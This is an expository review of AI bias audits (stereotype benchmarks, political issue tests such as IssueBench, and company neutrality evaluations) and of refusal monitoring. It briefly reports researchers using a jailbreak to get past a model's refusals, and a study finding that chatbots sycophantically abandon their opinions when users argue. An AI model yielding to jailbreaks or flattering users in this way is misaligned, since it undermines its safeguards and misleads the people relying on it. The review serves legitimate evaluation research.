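The longer list gave a higher score in 15 of 17 test runs. It also changed which models looked worst. BLOOM 3B did much worse than OPT-175B with six groups but much better with hundreds, partly because a single group moves a six-group score by almost 17 points. These were base models, without the later training that makes chatbots polite, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

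### Passing by answering "unknown"

Current chatbots do very well on BBQ. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored 99.7%. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that GPT-4 declined to answer 98% of the time on BBQ, and object that such tests count refusals as fair.

A model is right to answer "unknown" when a question doesn't give enough information to identify the secretary. But a good score on such questions is weak evidence of how the model behaves when "unknown" isn't an option. If a user asks for a story about a secretary, for example, the model has to decide what kind of person the secretary is.

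### Stories in ten languages

Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI-testing company Giskard, built StereoTales from stories written by language models. Each prompt specifies one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model writes about 200 words and makes up everything else. The facts come from a list of 79 values of 19 attributes, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories in each of ten languages. The 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories in total.

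Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, job, religion and so on. The team looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often, which they measured by lift:

**Lift = share of characters with trait B when the prompt specifies trait A / share of all characters with trait B**

The study reports a lift of 2.7 for conservative and retired characters, equivalent to 27% of conservative characters being retired when 10% of all characters are. The team kept pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 out of 5.

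Every model produced harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models tended to make low-income characters poorly educated and to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts. In 12 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish, with a lift of 8.8.

Most of these stereotypes would not have appeared in an audit of gender and race. Le Jeune and colleagues' online table lists 118 harmful pairs found across all languages. Only four concern men or women, such as the link between women and administrative work. Another 24 concern non-binary, transgender or cisgender people, or geographic origin, which is the closest attribute to race on the list. The other 90, about three quarters, concern neither gender nor geographic origin.

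That share largely reflects the list's length, since about 70% of the possible pairings of the 19 attributes don't involve gender or origin either. The count shows that a narrower audit couldn't have found the stereotypes about income or education, but not that they are more common than stereotypes about gender. Even with 19 attributes, the list leaves out race itself.

An audit that counted only men and women could also have been misleading. About 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men, so the two models would have looked like opposites. The audit would not have shown that both models made low-income characters poorly educated.

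The harm ratings are less certain than the associations. About eight people rated each pair, all from a panel that was 90% White, and some of the pairs they called harmful, such as poor health and disability, are debatable. British raters may also have missed some stereotypes from other countries.

The harmful associations also varied with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Models linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. An auditor who tests only in English will therefore miss many stereotypes, however many groups are on the list.

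### Letting a program choose what to test

People wrote the StereoTales list, while two projects from 2025 relied more on language models, one to find new situations and the other to find new categories.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, created a benchmark called CAB by a process like selective breeding. A language model writes a realistic question that mentions the user's identity, for example from a male or female founder who wants help proposing how to divide a new company's shares. The model under test answers each version three times. Another model, the judge, then compares the answers and gives four ratings: how biased they are (B, from 1 to 5), how relevant the person's identity is to the question (R, from 1 to 5), how openly the answers acknowledge the bias (A, from 1 to 5), and whether the difference comes from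 refusing one version (F, from 0 to 1). The ratings combine into a single score:

**Fitness = B × (1 − R/5) × (1 − A/5) × (1 − F/2)**

The highest possible score is 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2, for a severe bias that is irrelevant to the question and that the model doesn't acknowledge. If the difference comes from a refusal, the score is halved to 1.6. The program keeps the questions with high scores, rewrites or replaces many of the others, and puts more effort into subjects where it has already found bias. The researchers then removed poor questions by hand, leaving about 400.

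Of the nine models the researchers tested, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the least bias and Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B the most. No model's average score was above 1, but more than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one model. Grok 4 proposed 40% of the shares and the final say on decisions for the male founder, but an equal split and a role that included team building for the female founder. Scores fell by about 40% when the researchers signalled identity through names instead of stating it.

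CAB covers only sex, race and religion, so it widens the range of situations much more than the range of identities. The founder example repeats a familiar stereotype about men and leadership, but in a situation that standard questions about doctors and secretaries wouldn't cover. Because the program searches for bias, its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter bias. The atlas of everyday decisions by Alexander and colleagues has the same limitation.

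Rani and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to suggest categories instead of fixing them in advance. They gave it 150,000 photo captions and asked which biases each might involve. After merging similar suggestions, they had 31 categories and 473,602 questions, which they called OpenBiasBench. Some categories are familiar, such as age and race, while others are less often studied, such as family status. Some aren't about people at all. For example, one item describes a woman under a pink umbrella and asks about the weather. The correct answer is "unknown". A model that answers "rainy" has made an unsupported assumption but hasn't treated anyone unfairly, so the 31 categories include some that aren't about fairness.

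The team tested DeBERTa and RoBERTa, two models much smaller and older than current chatbots. After ordinary training in answering questions, DeBERTa answered 88% of the questions about race correctly, but only 53% of those about family status and 37% of those about culture. An audit of race alone would have made it look much better than it was. RoBERTa, however, scored between 31% and 34% on all three, so its score on race was a good guide to the other two.

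### Capitalists, immigrants and people without degrees

Bali, Farsi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Subtle Biases*, chose five attributes they considered neglected: residency status, economic ideology, physical fitness, education and attitude to AI. They prepared 1,016 short scenarios, most of them in pairs, with an ethical act in one and an unethical act in the other, and asked 12 models how likely members of each group were to do each act. The models rated each likelihood from "very low" (1) to "very high" (5), and the researchers converted the ratings into shares.

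Suppose a model rates citizens and immigrants as equally likely to return a lost wallet, so each group's share is 0.5. It rates citizens 2 and immigrants 3 for keeping the wallet, which gives shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Each group's score is its share for returning the wallet minus its share for keeping it, so citizens score +0.1 and immigrants −0.1. A negative score means the model associates the group more with bad behaviour than with good.

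All 12 models gave negative scores to capitalists, AI sceptics, overweight people and people without a university degree. GPT-5 gave them −0.19, −0.27, −0.15 and −0.10 respectively. It gave both citizens and immigrants zero, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gave immigrants −0.51. A longer list can also show where a model has no measurable bias.

An audit of gender and race would have missed these findings because it wouldn't have compared any of these groups. It is less clear how much the findings matter. The models had to judge strangers from a single label, which few real tasks require. The scores within each attribute also add up to about zero, so favouring socialists necessarily lowers the scores of capitalists or communists. And a low opinion of AI sceptics probably does less damage than a low opinion of people without degrees, who are disadvantaged in many other parts of life.

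### Household registration in China

Caste is a common example of an attribute missing from American lists. Household registration in China, known as *hukou*, is another, and BBQ has no category for it. The system ties people to a place and has traditionally classed them as rural or urban. A family that moves to a city without local registration may have trouble getting its children into a state school there. *GeWu*, by Lin, Zhou and colleagues, measured how models handle *hukou*.

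GeWu contains 60,192 questions about 14 attributes. Lin and colleagues took scenarios from an earlier Chinese benchmark and had a language model rewrite them in more detail. The model under test has to pick which of two people is better or worse in some respect, or answer "cannot determine". Its bias score is 1 minus the probability it assigns to "cannot determine".

| Attribute | DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-4-32B | Qwen3-32B |
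|---|---|---|---|
| Household registration | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Gender | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Race | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Religion | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Household registration had the highest score, or came within 0.03 of it, in each of the 11 models whose scores the study lists by attribute, and it always scored above gender and race. An auditor using an American list would have found some bias but missed the attribute with the most. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training works best for prominent, publicly sensitive groups, which fits their data, but they didn't test this explanation.

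The score rises whichever person the model picks, so it doesn't show whether the model is biased against people with rural registration. The added detail can also give a model a legitimate reason to choose one person over the other. In one scenario, a woman with a computer science degree from a leading university competes for a job with a man who has built three successful apps, and preferring one of them isn't necessarily prejudice. But household registration also stood out in the original, less detailed scenarios, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.59 for it, 0.22 for gender and 0.03 for race.

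### Whether gender can stand in for other attributes

Technical papers on fairness often call the protected attribute *A*, give race or gender as an example, and treat the choice as unimportant. Wang argues that identities are not interchangeable, and that researchers who apply a method designed for one attribute to another should explain why it still works. She thinks some attributes can share a method. Researchers can measure wage gaps in much the same way for women and for disabled people, and doing so may draw attention to a neglected group.

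Wang's argument rests on differences in how discrimination works. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, so a model that uses postcodes is more likely to produce racial gaps than gender gaps. The stereotype that Asian people are good at maths can harm them, but the same claim about women does not. Hate speech detectors work better when tailored to the kind of group under attack. Reviewers have asked her to repeat a name-based test of racial bias for disability, although names don't signal disability.

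In GeWu, models' results on gender don't predict how much bias they show on other attributes, but do predict which models do better. DeepSeek-V3's score of 0.57 for gender is far below its score for household registration and far above its score for religion. Yet the 11 models rank in nearly the same order on gender as on household registration, with a correlation of about 0.88. This gives some support to using gender as a stand-in for other attributes in a narrow audit. In Simson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the fairness rankings were almost unrelated.

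The likely reason is that multiple-choice tests partly measure a general tendency to choose "unknown", which can carry over from one attribute to another. Rani and colleagues trained DeBERTa on BBQ questions about age, gender, disability, religion and socio-economic status. Afterwards it also answered 95% of the ambiguous questions about race correctly, and nearly all of those about sexual orientation. The tendency carried over unevenly when they trained a multilingual model on English questions and tested it in Korean. That model got all the ambiguous questions about gender right, but only 71% of those about nationality and 62% of those about religion.

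Gender is also a poor guide to how well models judge stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models to rate the same associations as the British panel. On average, the models rated associations involving gender as 0.12 points more harmful than the panel did on the five-point scale, and those involving age, religion, education, income and immigration status as 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful. The differences are small and depend on who was on the panel. Still, a developer who checked only gender would conclude that the models were a little too cautious, when they weren't cautious enough on most of the other attributes.

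An audit of gender may help a buyer choose between two chatbots, but it can't show that the one that scores better treats migrants or religious minorities well.

### Stances and refusals

Even the political attributes on these lists describe people, so neither StereoTales nor the study by Bali and colleagues can show which side a model's answers would favor on pensions or taxes. Leaving the categories open doesn't solve this if the source material is too narrow. Gemini derived categories such as weather and meal times from photo captions, but captions are unlikely to yield a category such as abortion law.

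Refusals also get little attention. BBQ counts "unknown" as correct on every ambiguous question. CAB records when a model refuses only one version of a question, but it halves the score, so its search favours questions that the model answers for everyone. Bali and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 kept answering "unknown" to questions about political ideologies, but mention this only as unexpected behaviour. Adding groups doesn't help find refusals that apply to every user, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss abortion.

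## Experiments on how models treat public issues

The result of an issue test depends on which issues it includes, because a model may take sides on climate policy and stay neutral on abortion. IssueBench is the most realistic of the large issue tests because Röttger and colleagues took both its issues and the wording of its requests from real conversations.

### From 1.77 million messages to 212 issues

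Röttger and colleagues took the opening message of each conversation in five collections of conversations between people and chatbots, 1.77 million messages in all. They dropped those that weren't in English or were plainly about something else, such as programming. That left about 408,000, from which GPT-4 selected about 32,100 as related to politics. On 1,000 messages that people had labelled, GPT-4 was right 94.7% of the time.

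A clustering program grouped these messages by meaning into 396 clusters of at least 15 messages each. The researchers read the clusters, removed unsuitable ones, including 94 clusters of spam, and wrote one issue for each of the remaining 212. They kept the issues fairly specific, such as "the legalization of marijuana" instead of "marijuana".

The researchers also collected the ways people ask for help with writing. Four graduate students went through 8,700 such requests and replaced the subject of each with a blank, keeping the user's spelling mistakes. For example, a request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about" followed by a blank. The students cut "positive" because the researchers wanted to control the slant of the request themselves. Removing duplicates left 3,916 templates.

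Each issue has three framings, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The full test combines everything:

**212 issues × 3 framings × 3,916 templates = 2,490,576 prompts**

Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates, which produced 636,000 prompts. Using many wordings helps because any single one can skew the answer. For instance, a request for a speech may invite more enthusiasm than a request for a report.

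### Sorting the answers

The first eight models produced more than 25 million answers, too many for people to read, so Röttger and colleagues used one of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, to place each answer on a scale from "only pro" to "only con" or mark it as a refusal. They chose this classifier after comparing 13 models on 500 answers that two researchers had labelled by hand. The two researchers disagreed on only 14 of those answers.

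Röttger and colleagues scored the classifiers by macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of answers the classifier put there that were correct with the share of the category's answers that it found. Macro F1 is the average over all categories, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.77. Most of its errors were between "only" and "mostly", and merging those labels raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook support for opposition. In the published version of the study, they checked 900 answers from the main experiment and got a score of 0.78.

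The classifier is therefore better at identifying which side an answer takes than how one-sided it is. This affects the results because a clear tendency requires at least half of the answers to fall at the same point. If 45% of a model's answers are "only pro" and 45% are "mostly pro", the model shows no clear tendency by this rule, even though 90% of its answers support the issue. A model probably takes sides on more issues than the published counts suggest.

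### What the models wrote when nobody asked for a side

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues. It took a side on 111 of these, 67 in favour and 44 against, and was neutral on the other 69.

Most people would want some of this. The model wrote most negatively about subjects such as domestic violence and the Holocaust. The list has 25 issues about crime or hateful ideologies, so at least 86 of the 111 are about something else. Few people would object to an essay in favour of helping the homeless, one of the model's most positive subjects. But its most positive subjects also included cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, which divide Americans.

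An audit that compares groups of users can't find a slant that every user gets. An audit of a single issue could miss it too. GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion, so an auditor who tested only abortion would have thought the model neutral in general.

Users who ask for a particular side usually get it. On request, GPT-4o-mini gave consistently positive answers on 167 issues and consistently negative ones on 197. However, on 77 issues, most answers to the positively worded prompts also mentioned drawbacks that the prompt hadn't asked for. Across all the models, the more often a model's default answers on an issue were "only pro", the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request (a correlation of −0.58). A default stance can therefore also affect users who ask for the opposite one.

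To see whether the stances matched a party's, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. Twenty of its questions matched issues on their list. They scored both voters and models on each issue as the share in favour minus the share against. A model would score +0.60 if 70% of its essays supported a position, 10% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On some issues, the models went further than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5.

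This holds for all eight models the team tested in November 2024 and for the two it added in July 2025, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini. But the 20 issues are less than a tenth of the list, and the parties are far apart on them. The volunteers on iSideWith also may not represent American voters. The result doesn't show that any developer wanted its model to lean Democratic. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness.

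### Newer models and the Swedish election

All those models are now old. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 policy proposals from three voter guides (online questionnaires that match people with parties) and added ten of their own. They translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish and collected answers from six models in July and August 2026.

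The table shows how many of the 107 neutrally worded proposals produced a clear tendency:

| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | No clear tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

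OpenAI's model was neutral on 72% of the proposals, while GPT-4o-mini was neutral on 33% of the IssueBench issues. OpenAI may have made its models more neutral between the two tests, but the tests also differ in language and in the issues they cover.

No model clearly opposed any proposal, not even the one to leave the European Union. This probably has more to do with the wording than with politics. In Bruinsma and colleagues' example, the "neutral" request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a case in favour. IssueBench's neutral framing would be closer to "Sweden and the euro".

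On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The parties most opposed to a third gender want that repeal, so a voter would be unlikely to support both proposals. The models seem to have argued for whatever the request proposed.

Grok's answers are harder to explain this way, because it scored −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal. It was also more conservative than the others on migration and crime. On whether teachers and health workers should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged about zero. In IssueBench, by contrast, Grok-3-mini was very similar to the other models, and the clearest disagreements concerned Chinese politics. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were more neutral about internet restrictions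 in China and more positive about its political system.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The distance measure is also hard to interpret because Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A perfectly neutral model would look closest to whichever party gave the fewest strong answers, so a short distance may reflect a party's moderation more than a model's agreement with it.

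The results are also preliminary because Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the answers, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human labels when they released the study.

### Where the topics come from

Researchers who don't start from users' messages usually take their issues from a list made for another purpose. OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023, uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. Because people have already answered these questions, researchers can see which group's answers a model's answers most resemble, such as those of Democrats or people over 65.

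Other experiments use the Political Compass, an online quiz with 62 statements. People agree or disagree with each, and the quiz turns their answers into two coordinates, one for economic left and right and one for authoritarian and libertarian views. The coordinates are easy to chart, but they can hide how a model answers on individual issues. A model whose answers strongly favour both generous welfare and very low taxes might end up in the middle of the economic axis, next to a model whose answers show no strong views.

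Critics object even more to the quiz's format, since few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Röttger and others (2024) found that models forced to pick an option often express different views than they do in open-ended answers. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which takes its issues from US Supreme Court cases, cites that finding as a reason for caution about fixed answers. The quiz is still in use. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives models Political Compass coordinates, but leaves for a later revision a formal test of whether these correlate with the models' performance on a practical detection task.

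Voter guides and parliamentary votes are useful for testing models because parties have taken a position on every item. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) had models answer the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular German voter guide, and found that they agreed most with left-leaning parties. The tendency was strongest in larger models, and the language of the questions changed the results. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) asked models how they would vote on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They also write that researchers have done substantial work on gender and race but little systematic work on political bias.

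Each source is likely to leave something out:

| Source of topics | Example | What the list may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | Röttger and colleagues | Subjects that people rarely bring to a chatbot |
| Opinion polls | OpinionQA | Subjects too new or too local for a national poll |
| A fixed quiz | Political Compass | Anything its authors didn't think of |
| Voter guides | Exler and colleagues | Questions on which the main parties agree |
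| Parliamentary votes | Chen and Elderson Nosti | Questions that never came to a vote |

The gap in the voter guides could be serious. If every large party supports a policy that many citizens oppose, the guide's designers have little reason to include it, since it wouldn't help anyone choose a party. An auditor using the guide wouldn't find out whether chatbots treat those citizens' objections fairly.

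### The companies' own tests

AI companies have also drawn up lists of public issues for testing their models. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political neutrality within four months of the July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the US government.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics. Some, such as immigration and energy independence, come from the platforms of the main American parties, and others, such as gender roles and parenting, are cultural. OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

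GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1, two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones.

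Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the details of OpenAI's paper don't match the company's talk of objectivity. Two of the five faults do concern how the model responds to the user's attitude rather than what it writes about the issue. A model could avoid both and still favour one side of every debate, although the grader should then mark it down for uneven coverage.

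OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, as the company acknowledges. If one answer in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers in each pair are equally helpful, so a model would do badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

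| Model | Even-handedness | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors' models, which is an obvious conflict of interest. It tried to address this by having GPT-5 grade some of the answers too, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions so others can repeat the test. The models ran under somewhat different conditions, because Claude, Grok and Llama had standing instructions from their developers while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the result.

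Grok did well in Anthropic's test but took sides more than any other model in the Swedish one, while OpenAI's model showed the opposite pattern. The tests used different versions of the models, but even a single version could produce both results. Anthropic mostly measured whether a model serves both sides equally well when asked, and Bruinsma and colleagues measured what it writes when nobody specifies a side. A model could treat both sides equally in the first case and still favor one in the second.

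OpenAI says it built its test to track bias continually, and Anthropic has reported on political bias with each new model since February 2025. A safety report that Anthropic published in June 2026 covers political even-handedness right before BBQ, the multiple-choice test of bias against groups. Anthropic also reported that month that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models perform much like earlier ones on bias.

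Both tests mostly concern American politics. Anthropic weighted every topic equally, so a minor dispute counted as much as an issue that decides an election. The company suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much the public cares about them.

### How the choice of topics changes the result

If models leaned the same way on everything, it would hardly matter which issues an auditor tested. Several studies show that they don't.

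*Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 42 survey questions to compare how 43 models respond to topics that divide Americans sharply and topics that divide them less. The highly polarised topics were the presidential race, immigration, abortion, and which party handles various problems better. The less polarised ones were foreign policy, discrimination, climate change, misinformation and the importance of various national problems.

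Most models leaned towards the Democrats on polarised topics. When asked in October 2024 how they would vote, 26 models chose the Democratic candidate more often and five chose Donald Trump more often. On less polarised topics, the models mostly gave similar answers without a clear partisan lean. The models also had to pick the true statement from pairs in which the truth favoured Republicans three times out of five. Twenty-five of them were right more than 60% of the time.

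But part of this contrast comes from the scoring. On the polarised topics, Yang and colleagues scored each answer from pro-Republican to pro-Democrat. On the others, they mostly scored how much concern the answer expressed or how accurate it was, so a partisan lean couldn't show up in the same way. A model whose answers express strong concern about climate change gets a high score for concern, although in America that concern is more common among Democrats.

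Abortion appears in both sets. On abortion law and the rights of a fetus, some models sided with Democrats and others with Republicans, but nearly all rated abortion as a very important national problem. An auditor could therefore report either deep division or broad agreement on abortion, depending on the question.

In a revised version, which appeared in a journal as Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond partisan leaning*, the team gave each model a single score for the polarised topics. It starts with the share of pro-Democratic answers minus the share of pro-Republican ones and shrinks the result if the answers are inconsistent:

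**Weighted bias score = (Democratic share − Republican share) × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3)**

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It ranges from 0, when all answers fall in one category, to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, when they are evenly split among Democratic, Republican and neutral. A model with 80% Democratic and 20% neutral answers has an entropy of about 0.72 and a score of 0.8 × (1 − 0.72/1.58), or about 0.44. The average score across 41 models was 0.23, a mild Democratic lean.

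A score like this can't show how a model's political lean varies by topic. If a model always took the Democratic side on abortion and the Republican side on immigration, with equal numbers of questions on each, it would score 0, just like a model that was neutral on both.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares topics more fairly because it measures every answer on the same scale. It compares models' answers to 46 questions from a large American election survey with those of voters. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of the models were to the left of the average strong Democrat. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. An auditor who tested only the first four topics would call the models far left, but would probably call them moderate after testing only the last three.

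An individual model's political leaning could vary considerably between issues. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection and opposed restrictive migration policy, but barely leaned either way on law and order. This variation might also explain why Bruinsma and colleagues found little partisan pattern overall, since crime and migration were prominent on their list, although they used different models and prompted them in Swedish.

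Wording still affects the results when a test covers a longer list of issues. In *MillStone* (2025), a test of controversial issues, the models agreed almost unanimously on about a quarter of the issues and often disagreed on the rest. Claude Opus 4 was the only model that strongly opposed school uniforms. Yet every model that took the full test chose the "pro" side more often than the "con" side. As in Sweden, the models' apparent opinions may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with the proposal. An auditor can check for this by also testing the opposite proposal, such as a ban on school uniforms.

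### What issue tests leave out

Even a list drawn from real users reflects many decisions by researchers. Röttger and colleagues removed 39 clusters of very toxic messages, including one of anti-LGBTQ sentiments. They had good reasons, but a model is most likely to refuse or lecture the user when a message is hostile. Their finding that models almost never refuse neutrally worded requests is therefore weak evidence of how models treat people with offensive views.

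Less common subjects also dropped out, because about 12,500 of the 32,100 political messages (39%) didn't fit into any cluster. Others may have been lost earlier, when GPT-4 selected the political messages. The researchers had labelled 15.5% of their sample as relevant or borderline, but GPT-4 selected only about 8% of all the messages, so it probably missed many borderline ones. These could well include messages about everyday subjects with a political side, such as parenting, which OpenAI deliberately put on its list.

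The messages don't come from a cross-section of users, either. PRISM, a dataset built to study how people's preferences differ, supplied less than 0.5% of the original messages but over 9% of the political ones. People who know they are in a study may raise different subjects from people who want help with an essay.

The exclusion of other languages matters because a model's stance can change with the language, and because an English list leaves out issues that people discuss only in, say, Hindi. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, adapted IssueBench to English and Chinese, with issues from American and Chinese news. On US-related governance and foreign policy, a model's origin predicted its bias better than the language did. They conclude that auditors need to measure political bias separately for each language and context.

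Most of these tests also stop after one answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had 13 chatbots debate 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese with a simulated user. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, was two to three times as common in debate as in answers to direct questions. Most models that had seemed to hold an opinion gave it up once the user started arguing, though Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept theirs. A model's first answer may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will say after a user keeps arguing.

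Some methods hide how often models refuse to answer. When a model refused, Yang and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. Llama-3.1-70B answered 49% of the questions without the jailbreak and 98% with it. This gave them enough answers to measure the model's lean, but the model would have refused an ordinary user asking the same questions about half the time.

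Finally, a stance score doesn't measure whether the text is true or which people it might harm. A "neutral" essay on immigration could give each side equal space and still get the crime figures wrong. IssueBench's prompts also contain no information about the user, so they can't show whether a model would write a different essay for an immigrant. An auditor would have to vary the user and the issue together to find out. With the 1,000 templates and only the neutral framing, comparing two groups on all 212 issues would take 424,000 requests per model.

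The results can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because OpenAI can attach the label "GPT Chat Latest" to a new model at any time. Bruinsma and colleagues don't assume that a model with the same name will behave the same way later, so they recorded the exact version and dates.

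## Repeated monitoring of deployed models across hundreds of issues

Researchers who audit a model once can't tell whether it behaves differently a month later. AI Watchman, which Dai and colleagues launched in 2025, sends the same requests to the same models every two weeks and publishes the results on a website. It measures refusals instead of stances. The team made the topic list long because they consider fairness research too narrow. In support, they cite a 2025 study by Gabriel Lima and others of how ordinary people perceive algorithmic discrimination.

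### From 421 topics to 3,121 pages

Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web, such as the Cultural Revolution and the one-child policy. They then sorted all 421 into 52 categories. The categories for abortion, gun policy and drug policy have one topic each, while the one for elections has 25. Pew studies more than political disputes, so the list also includes texting, friendships and leisure.

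For each topic, the team searched Wikipedia and kept up to ten pages. They had to check the results by hand because some were irrelevant. For example, a search for "U.S. Global Image" returned a page on image segmentation, a computing technique. Some pages belong to several topics, so each full run covers 3,774 topic-page pairs drawn from 3,121 different pages.

AI Watchman sends each Wikipedia page to a model after the words "repeat after me:". It tests GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it also tests DeepSeek's chatbot on Chinese translations of the pages. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags violence, hate, sexual content and similar problems. The team always uses the same version of each page, so edits to Wikipedia can't change the results. A response counts as a refusal if it contains an error code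 or a phrase such as "I can't repeat".

Asking a chatbot to repeat a Wikipedia page has two advantages over asking it to write an essay, although users don't need chatbots to do this. First, Wikipedia pages are mostly neutral and seldom contain insults, so a refusal probably has something to do with the subject. Second, people can more easily agree on the right result. Those who disagree about abortion may still agree that a chatbot should be able to repeat an encyclopedia page about it.

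### How often the models refused

Overall refusal rates were low, but DeepSeek refused almost a third of the pages on the Chinese topics:

| System | All topics | Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek's average refusal rate on the Chinese topics is 30.9%. Those 20 topics are less than 5% of the list, but they probably account for more than half of DeepSeek's refusals in English. If they have about nine pages each, like the average topic, DeepSeek's refusal rate in English would be about 1% without them. An auditor who used only Pew's topics would probably have concluded that DeepSeek refuses about as rarely as GPT-5.

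Nearly all of the drop in refusal rate from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 came from fewer refusals that mentioned the length of the text. GPT-4.1 gave this reason for 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without these refusals, both models' refusal rates would be between 1.1% and 1.2%.

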